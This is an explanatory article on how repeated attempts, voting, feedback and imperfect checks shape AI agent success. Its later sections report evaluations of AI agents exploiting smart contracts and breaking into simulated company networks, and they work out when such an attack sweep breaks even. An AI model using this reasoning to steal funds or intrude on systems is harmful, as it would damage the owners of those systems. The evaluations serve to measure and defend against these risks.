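Voting takes more attempts than a true check and works in fewer cases. In the 32-step example with p = 0.8, requiring a lead of three votes at each step would finish the task 61% of the time and take about 155 attempts on average. Requiring a lead of five would raise that to 97% but take about 266 attempts, compared with 40 for the perfect step check. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, whereas a true check can pick out a success that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

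The puzzle suited this method unusually well, and few real projects have all the features that helped. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and each move depended only on a short description of the position. The moves were about equally difficult, and votes were easy to count because matching answers were identical. Errors were mostly unrelated. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got none of them wrong both times. The system also voted before committing to a move, so a wrong answer did no damage.

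In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting on a less convenient puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces change places. With 11 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time when each move needed a three-vote lead. With 12 on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and the model solved it only 16% of the time. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, often because it lost count of a long row of identical pieces.

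When an agent picks one wrong move more often than the right one, requiring a larger voting lead makes the step less reliable. If the right move comes up 40% of the time and the wrong move 60%, the right move is the first to lead by three votes 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten votes only 2% of the time. With a perfect check, the agent would find the right move in 2.5 attempts on average.

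Pushkin and Abbé raised success with 12 pieces from 16% to 56% by having the model predict eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, then pooling the predictions for the next move. Different models also struggled with different moves, so combining models might help further.

### Models that err more after seeing their errors

MAKER's fresh calls also helped by keeping the model from seeing its earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such mistakes matter. It gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made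 an error in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Since the histories were equally long, their length could not explain the difference. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still lowered their accuracy.

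Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This matters for current agents, which commonly reason before they act. Models without reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns, but asking them to check their own answers gave mixed results.

Hiding mistakes is riskier when they have changed something outside the conversation. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. When a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the agents' accuracy on the remaining entries rose from 51% to 66%. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agents had already saved the correct value, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in the grid,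 and the agents had less reason to fix it because the history no longer showed the mistake.

### What an agent can learn from a failed attempt

So far, we have assumed that each retry is independent and has the same probability of success, p. Feedback may raise p by showing the agent what to change. For example, the agent might learn from a failing software test which function returned the wrong value, or from partial progress which half of a plan to keep.

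Small changes in p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, after a failure have large effects over 32 steps. If the agent gets three checked attempts per step and p stays at 0.8, it finishes the task 77% of the time. If feedback raises p to 0.9 after the first failure, the agent finishes 94% of the time. But if the failed attempt misleads the agent and p drops to 0.5, it finishes only 19% of the time. An agent that cannot use feedback well may therefore do better by restarting the step from scratch.

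Developers mostly favor refining one attempt with feedback over making several separate attempts. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the code of coding agents and found that six of the nine in which the model directs the work rely entirely on refining a single attempt. SWE-agent's retry system combines the two approaches by making several separate attempts, each with feedback, and having a reviewer model choose among them.

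How much a model gains from revising its work after feedback depends on the model and the task. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that three models solved more programming tasks over successive rounds of running and revising their code, with most of the useful corrections in the early and middle rounds. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that for small coding models with the same budget, fresh attempts beat repairs, much as Li and Li found for mathematical proofs. Training can help models use feedback. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), describes RLEF, which trains models to correct their code in response to real error messages, and reports that they then need fewer attempts.

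Agents can also carry lessons from one complete run to the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers used the results of earlier runs to write a plan for the agent, then revised it after further runs. GPT-5 became more reliable over two rounds. The model Kimi ended slightly better than it started, but got somewhat worse in the second round.

A score alone gives an agent less information than an error message, but it can still guide a search. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) asked agents to design training data for another model and scored each version. On a set of competition mathematics problems, three of the four agents improved on their first version, and the median gain was 25 percentage points. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 5, stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

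Agents sometimes ignore the feedback they get. *DeLoop* (2026) studied runs in which an agent repeated an earlier action and got the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of these runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without such loops. Part of the gap may be because agents get stuck more often on harder tasks. Training on examples of this behaviour cut looping in one small model from 57.3% to 6.1%, so at least some looping is avoidable.

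Other failures produce no feedback. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when they had to prepare for later needs without an error to prompt them. Ten of the agent setups completed all three steps of growing food, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

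## How many extra successes do extra attempts buy?

In some tasks, an agent has nothing useful to check along the way. It produces several complete candidates, such as proofs, programs or answers, and submits one. Extra candidates help only if they raise the chance of having a correct one and the agent then selects it.

### From coverage to real successes

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Coverage kept rising as attempts per problem increased from one to 10,000, and on several sets each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. Some of the weakest models gained most. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. But no Pythia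 model solved any of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

Several attempts with a cheap model could also beat one attempt with an expensive model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Newer models have replaced all three, but the same trade-off arises whenever a weaker model is much cheaper.

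These are real successes only because software tests could identify the working fixes. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, most of the extra correct answers went unused. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school-level word problems and found it valid in over 90% of cases, so the answers were usually not lucky guesses, and a better check might have been able to identify them from their reasoning.

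Taking the most frequent answer is a poor substitute for checking answers, because more attempts don't help when the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed records of a small Llama model's 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 45%, a level it had reached by about 64 attempts.

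Coverage is therefore the success rate an agent would have with a perfect check. Agents succeed less often than the simple retry formula predicts because problems differ in difficulty, which slows the growth of coverage, and because checks pass some wrong answers, which keeps the success rate below coverage.

### Unequal difficulty

Unequal difficulty is why Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 61% coverage after ten tries at MATH problems, not 96%. It took 10,000 tries to reach 98%.

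Using the average success rate overestimates coverage when some problems are harder than others. Suppose an agent solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% coverage after two attempts and 99.9% after ten. But two attempts solve the easy problem 99% of the time and the hard one 19% of the time, for an average of 59%. After ten attempts, the average is still only 83%. Extra attempts at the easy problem add little because the agent has usually solved it already, and the hard problem needs far more attempts than a 50% success rate would imply.

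The shortfall could also arise if attempts at the same problem were too similar, but Bay and Yearick found almost no sign of this. When the same small Llama model tried the same problems in five separate sessions, its success rate on each problem barely changed between sessions. The formula for a single task therefore seems to work well for plain repeated sampling.

### How a mix of problems produces a power law

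Coverage grew surprisingly slowly. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all have failed is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100. But over a whole set of problems, Brown and colleagues found that the unsolved share often shrank much more slowly, following a power law. After k attempts, it was roughly proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b, so each doubling of the attempts cut it by about the same factor.

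Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both patterns can hold at once. Suppose p varies evenly across problems, from 0 to 100%. After k attempts, the average share left unsolved is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

This leaves 9% of problems unsolved after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every problem had p = 50%, the same average, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved.

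If a single attempt solves a problem with probability p, then k attempts will solve most problems whose p is well above 1/k and few whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is about 1/k, so doubling the number of attempts only halves it.

Other mixes of difficulty give other exponents. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues state this result for the negative logarithm of coverage, which almost equals the unsolved share once coverage is high. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies that the density of very hard problems has this form.

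When b is smaller, more problems are nearly hopeless and extra attempts help less. To halve the unsolved share, an agent must multiply its attempts by 2^(1/b), which is 2 if b = 1, 4 if b = 0.5 and 16 if b = 0.25. With b = 0.5, an agent that has made 1,000 attempts at each problem needs 3,000 more on each remaining problem to solve half of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. As predicted, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and the distribution of success rates had the right shape near zero. They suspect that the power law arises partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are also more likely to pursue results that look like power laws. The power law describes a collection of problems, so someone who cares about one task still has to use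 the exponential formula, with a p that they may not know.

### Hard problems and impossible ones

If an agent has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Coverage grew more and more slowly and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Across all runs of all the models Epoch AI had tested, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once.

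Those models are now out of date, and faults in the test can also cause such a plateau. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an audit by Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the original problems. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the school-level word problems, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that after 1,024 failures and no successes, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, could still be as high as about 0.29% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 1,024 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

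This makes it hard to predict what a much larger number of attempts would achieve. Suppose an agent attempts each of many problems once and solves half of them. A second attempt at each would raise coverage to 75% if every problem has p = 50%, but would leave it at 50% if the agent always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Testing more problems once each would not distinguish these cases, but a second attempt at each problem would. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that results from n attempts per problem do not determine coverage beyond n attempts. Any forecast past that point relies on an assumption about problems that the agent has rarely or never solved.

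The assumption can still be a good one. Iyengar used 32 attempts per problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and programming problems. A fitted power law was off by 2.6 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to plan a budget for a whole set of problems, but it doesn't show whether a particular unsolved problem will ever be solved.

Switching to a different model helps less than it would if models failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Splitting the attempts on MATH between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B raised coverage by 1.6 points, but would have raised it by about 5 if their failures had been independent. Developers had submitted 175 agent systems to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. For 67 of the faults, fewer than 5% of the systems produced a fix, and for 26, none did.

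When it doesn't matter which problems get solved, an agent can avoid much of this by moving on after failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares two ways of dividing the same number of attempts among 1,319 word problems with a perfect check. With an average of one attempt per problem, a model that stuck with each problem until it succeeded solved 33.6% of them, while a model that moved on after failures solved 81.3%. With three attempts per problem, the figures were nearly equal, at 98.3% and 99.0%. Persistence solves fewer problems when attempts are limited because a few hard problems use up most of them.

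### The precision ceiling

Unequal difficulty slows an agent's progress, but more attempts still help on any problem with p above zero. A check that passes wrong answers imposes a stricter limit, because further attempts eventually stop helping at all.

Suppose an agent makes up to N attempts and hands in the first one that passes the check. As before, p is the per-attempt success rate, and t and f are the check's true and false acceptance rates. A single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

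a = tp

It passes the check, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

The agent hands in a correct result on attempt number i if the check rejects the first i − 1 attempts and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(i − 1) × a. Adding this up over all N attempts gives

P(success) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when the agent makes all N attempts first and then picks at random among those that passed. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 100% as N grows. The other part, a/s, is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. It does not depend on N, so no number of attempts can push the success rate above this *precision ceiling*.

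For an agent with p = 1% and a check that never rejects a success (t = 1), the ceiling can be very low:

| False acceptance rate (f) | Success after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 300 | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 61% | 88% | 91% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Even a check that passes only 1% of failures limits this agent to succeeding about half the time. In 1,000 attempts, the agent produces 10 successes and 990 failures, and the check passes about 10 of the failures, so at most about half of the accepted attempts are right. If the check passes 10% of failures, it accepts 99 wrong attempts along with the 10 right ones, and the agent succeeds at most 9% of the time.

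The table also shows that a flawed check does little harm when the agent makes few attempts. After ten attempts, a check with f = 1% works almost as well as a perfect one, because it has probably not yet passed a failure. Iyengar shows that wrong acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N × f × (1 − p), which is small as long as N is well below 1/f.

Even the worst check in the table raises the agent's success rate from 1% to 9%. When success is rare, a check can multiply the success rate by at most about t/f. With t = 1 and f = 10%, the limit is a tenfold increase, and the agent gets most of that increase within a few dozen attempts.

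### Rarer successes need a stricter check

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning the number of successes per failure. A check multiplies the odds by t/f:

odds that an accepted attempt is correct = [p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)

To reach a ceiling of 95%, successes must outnumber failures 19 to 1 among accepted attempts. With t = 1, an agent that succeeds half the time needs a check that passes at most one failure in 19. At p = 10%, the limit is one failure in 171. Each further tenfold drop in p requires a check roughly ten times stricter, with a limit of about one failure in 1,900 at p = 1% and one in 19,000 at p = 0.1%.

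Accepted attempts are least trustworthy on the tasks that need the most attempts, which is a problem for anyone hoping to get rare successes from a weak agent by retrying many times.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Human experts then judged samples of the passing answers and found 28% wrong for problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for those that had needed three or four, and 49% for those that had needed five to eight.

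The ceiling also depends on how the check's errors are distributed over tasks. Suppose that p = 1% and t = 1 on every task, and that the check wrongly passes 1% of failures on average. If f is 1% on every task, the ceiling is 50%. But if the check is perfect on nine tasks in ten and passes 10% of failures on the tenth, the average f is the same and the overall ceiling is 91%. The ceiling is 100% for the tasks with a perfect check and 9% for the rest. A ceiling calculated from the average false acceptance rate can therefore be too low for most tasks and far too high for a few.

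Wrongly rejecting a success is usually a smaller problem than wrongly accepting a failure. If the check never passed a failure, rejecting half of all successes would only double the number of attempts needed. If the check does pass some failures, wrong rejections also lower the ceiling. With p = 1% and f = 1%, reducing t from 100% to 50% lowers the ceiling from 50% to 34%.

Software tests make both kinds of error. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming contest problems on solutions known to be correct. For 35 of the problems, at least one of these solutions failed. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the faults gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix.

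How strict a check should be depends on how many attempts the agent can make. With a single attempt, the success rate is tp, so any check that rejects some successes lowers it. With many attempts, the ratio t/f matters most, and it may be worth rejecting many good attempts to keep out a few bad ones. In Iyengar's analysis of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a language model rated each proposed fix, and the agent submitted only those rated at least 50%. With one attempt per fault, this lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

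If the check gives a score, the agent can also submit the highest-scoring attempt. On the same software faults, this beat every fixed pass mark that Iyengar tried, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. The ceiling on the success rate then depends on how often the highest scores go to correct attempts, because an agent that makes many attempts will eventually produce the kind that the check overrates most.

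### An experiment with tests for code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much retrying can improve a weak model's results when the check is imperfect. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the thorough tests to determine which programs were really correct. They collected at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

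One task is to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that picked out the right numbers but cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. This limits how much retrying can make up for a lack of skill. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up, no matter how many attempts it makes. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

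Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But the precision ceiling implies the same result even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass. A weaker model writes more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong.

Iyengar's reanalysis of the same data supports this second explanation. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar instead measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it is higher for stronger models. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking of 17 models by f closely matched their ranking by skill. A likely reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a short list of tests is less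 likely to expose.

Both findings can be true because the models' success rates, p, differ so much. Suppose the weak model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 85%. If 1.5% of the weak model's failures pass (f = 1.5%), about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If 31% of the strong model's failures pass (f = 31%), only about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it fails on 15% of attempts rather than 90%.

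This means that f depends on the model as well as the check. A set of tests that rarely passed an old model's failures may pass many of a new model's, so someone who upgrades the model needs to measure f again. Iyengar found a partial remedy for checks that give a score. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. After Iyengar adjusted each pass mark so that 90% of either model's correct answers would pass, only 9 of the 19 did, as expected by chance. This remedy isn't available for tests that a program either passes or fails, because they have no pass mark to adjust.

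### When a wrong answer costs something

A wrong answer is often worse than no answer, because using a faulty program can do more damage than having no program. The results so far have counted the two the same, but Stroebl and colleagues scored them differently. They gave each correct program 1 point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, and gave a score of 0 if nothing passed. They then looked for the number of attempts that gave the highest average score, ignoring the computation used.

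The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

It may seem odd that the fifth attempt could be a worse bet than the first, when the model and the check have not changed. The reason is that the agent only makes a fifth attempt if the check has rejected the first four, and this mostly happens on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their data for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the agent solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The check passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The model gives these chances for each attempt, given that the check has rejected all earlier ones:

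| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should therefore stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the agent should make only one.

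These numbers depend heavily on the tests and the models. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. The best number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command models was much higher when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They tested only short programming tasks, and the models were much weaker than current ones. The figure of ten is less likely to apply elsewhere than the reasoning behind it, which is that a long run of rejections is a reason to stop when tasks vary in difficulty and wrong results do harm.

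### When the ceiling does not bind

The precision ceiling applies when the agent submits one accepted result and cannot replace it later. Examples are an exam answer and a program that a customer installs without further testing. The ceiling need not hold if the agent can use the result, see that it does not work and try again.

If the agent has p = 1% and a quick test that passes 10% of failures, about 109 of 1,000 attempts pass the test, and 10 of those really work. If the agent could use only one of the 109, it would succeed 9% of the time. If it can try them one after another, the 9% no longer limits whether it succeeds, only how many failed uses come first. It finds a working one after about 11 uses on average, compared with 100 without the quick test.

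A coding agent is often in this position. It may run a few quick tests on each proposed fix and then run the full set, which takes an hour, on those that pass. If a fix fails the full set, the agent loses an hour but can continue the task.

Actual use is then a second check. If it misses 1% of the failures that reach it, and its errors are unrelated to those of the quick test, the two checks together pass only 0.1% of failures, and the ceiling is 91%. If both checks tend to miss the same failures, the ceiling is lower. This is a risk when the same person writes both tests, or when several language models judge the same answer.

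The other condition is that failed uses must have only minor consequences and leave the agent able to continue. Suppose 5% of failed uses are terminal. Without a quick test, the agent with p = 1% would eventually succeed only 17% of the time, because it would usually hit a terminal failure first. With the quick test, it would succeed 67% of the time, because it would use far fewer failed attempts. If every failed use were terminal, its success rate with the test would drop back to 9%, the original precision ceiling.

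## What happens when an exploit or a transfer of funds confirms its own success?

For some harmful tasks, the target's response accurately shows whether an attempt succeeded. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that takes advantage of a flaw in a system. An agent that runs one can see whether the code worked or the server granted access, and an agent that tries to transfer funds can see whether the account balance rose. The result usually arrives within seconds and needs no human judge. Such a check passes nearly every success and almost no failures, so the precision ceiling hardly limits what retrying can achieve.

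In some of these tasks, an agent can also rehearse on a copy of the target, where its failed attempts use only computation and the owner has no chance to notice them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, describes a case on a mobile phone in its evaluation *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried its exploit on its own databases before using it on the target message.

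### Money as the measure of success

Theft from smart contracts has both features. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and handles trades, loans and payments automatically. Anyone can read the code, and no person approves each transaction, so a flaw can let a stranger take the funds directly.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, built SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent worked on a simulated copy of the blockchain. It started with a million tokens of the chain's currency and had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that exploited it. It could test the script and revise it. The researchers then ran the final script and counted a success if the agent's balance had risen by at least 0.1 tokens.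 Without that minimum, an agent could have passed by collecting tiny profits from price differences.

Ten models each had up to eight runs at each contract. Together, they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. These totals pool all ten models, so they overstate what a typical model could do. They also don't measure how often an attacker would find a flaw in practice, because every contract in the test was known to have one.

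Some of the models' training data may have included accounts of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are now about a year old, together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier than these had exploited 2%.

A balance also gives an agent more information than a pass or a fail. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack other pools of money with the same flaw. A pass-or-fail measure would count each run as one success. By continuing to watch its balance, an agent can tell that there is more to take, instead of stopping at its first success and missing most of the money.

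### How a one-in-1,400 success rate can pay

Xiao and colleagues then tested AI agents on contracts with no known flaws to find out whether an attacker could make a profit. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that implemented a standard type of token, had traded recently, had published their code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each tried once to exploit every remaining contract, again in simulation.

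Each agent found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 each on average, or $3,476 for the whole sweep. The average exploit therefore brought in $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, a profit of $109.

GPT-5 succeeded on 0.07% of its runs, about one in 1,400. Whether such a low rate pays depends on two other numbers. If a success brings in R and a run costs c, the average profit per run is

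pR − c

so the search pays whenever p is greater than c/R. Here c/R is $1.22/$1,847, or 0.066%, which is about one success in 1,500 runs. GPT-5 was just on the right side of that line.

The margin is too thin to show that such sweeps reliably make money, since this one would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw. With only two successes, similar sweeps could plausibly average anywhere from well below one find to about seven. But the success rate needed to break even falls as runs get cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of failed runs fell by the same proportion, an attacker could break even with one success in about 5,000 runs.

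The 0.07% is also an average over very different contracts. Most of them probably had no profitable flaw, so it made sense to try each one only once. Nearly all the money went on runs that found nothing, and an attacker who was better at guessing which contracts were flawed could avoid much of that expense.

### A working exploit and a report of a flaw

The sweep could break even because the check was almost free. Suppose the agents had only reported that contracts looked vulnerable, and someone had to investigate each report. The reports would include real flaws and some share of the 2,847 failures. The table shows how much the attacker could spend on each investigation before the sweep's $218 profit disappeared.

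| Share of failures reported as flaws (f) | Reports to investigate | Share of reports that are real | Break-even cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | $109 |
| 0.1% | about 5 | 41% | $45 |
| 1% | about 30 | 7% | $7 |
| 10% | about 287 | 0.7% | $0.76 |

An expert would need far more than $7 worth of time to check a plausible report, so a false report rate of 1% would make this search unprofitable. With an exploit, the agent can run the script and check the balance to see whether it worked.

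AI models can write convincing reports of software flaws that don't exist, with almost no effort from the sender, and maintainers of open-source projects have complained about the time they lose refuting them. Some programmes that pay for bug reports ask for a working demonstration, which shifts the work of checking to the sender. An agent that can run its own demonstration can discard its false findings before anyone else has to read them.

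Defenders can use the same check with less risk. A developer can have an agent attack a contract before releasing it and fix whatever the agent manages to exploit. In a two-week trial, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI models to look for faults in a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

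An exploit can work, and so pass a step check, while the whole attack is still unfinished. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the part of a common web browser that runs websites' code, and used it to run its own code. But the browser was tested without a protective layer that browsers normally have. Against an ordinary browser, the attacker would need a second exploit to get past that layer.

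### Why newer models gained less from extra runs

Xiao and colleagues found that additional runs helped the newest models less than those from a year earlier, even though extra runs should be especially useful when success is easy to recognise. They attribute the smaller gain to newer models finding the best line of attack more efficiently.

The retry formula shows why that would happen. Eight independent runs raise the chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^8. If p is 5%, the chance rises to 34%. The gain in percentage points is largest when p is about 26%, where eight runs raise the chance to 91%. Above that the gain shrinks, and at p = 90% it can be at most ten points. If p is practically zero, extra runs gain almost nothing. A better model raises p from the middle of this range to near the top on many tasks, and the tasks that remain unsolved may mostly be ones where its p is close to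 zero.

The finding is less certain because Xiao and colleagues measured the gain from extra runs in money. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value that agents could take from contracts exploited after the models' training. A model that exploits those two on its first run can gain little more money from extra runs, even if they would help it with many smaller contracts.

An attacker gains less from retrying with the newer models because the first run now achieves what used to take several, so the smaller gain does not make these models safer.

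### Thirty-two steps into a network

Stealing from a smart contract can take only a few steps. Breaking into a company's network usually takes many, but a lot of them also confirm their own success. For example, a password either opens an account or fails, and a command either runs on another computer or produces an error.

AISI measures this with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

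If the 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would require completing each step about 96% of the time, counting retries within the run. But the steps probably varied in difficulty. The seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than would be expected if the risk of failure were the same at every step. This suggests that the model found the early steps easier, or that some runs used up their budget before the end.

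AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

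Even at the lower rate of 30% per run, an attacker who could start again would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent runs. At 60%, four runs would give a 97% chance. These figures assume that a failed run does not make the next one less likely to succeed. That was true in the simulation, The Last Ones, which had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real company, a failed run that set off an alarm might prevent any further attempts.

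### One long run or many short ones

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens for each run at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it had tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. An attacker could not have replaced one 30-million-token run with fifteen fresh runs of two million, because each would have ended before the agent reached the later steps.

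On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also be enough for 25 short runs. If each short run had a 5% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, making them a much better choice than one long run. But if the model always solved one task in twenty and could never finish the others within 2 million tokens, its success rate would stay at 5% however many short runs it made.

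So an average success rate at a small budget can't show whether long runs or separate attempts are better. Long runs are better for very long tasks, since the agent has to get through the work at least once. Separate attempts are better for short tasks with a modest p, particularly when the agent tends to get stuck on a wrong early idea.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on the shorter tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The cost per success, meaning the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, should fall and then rise as the token budget grows, because very small budgets produce hardly any successes and very large ones waste tokens on runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on difficult tasks.

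Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, a measure of how long a task they can handle, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. This fits with the smaller gain from extra runs on SCONE-bench if newer models do more of their retrying inside a single run, where they can build on what they have learned.

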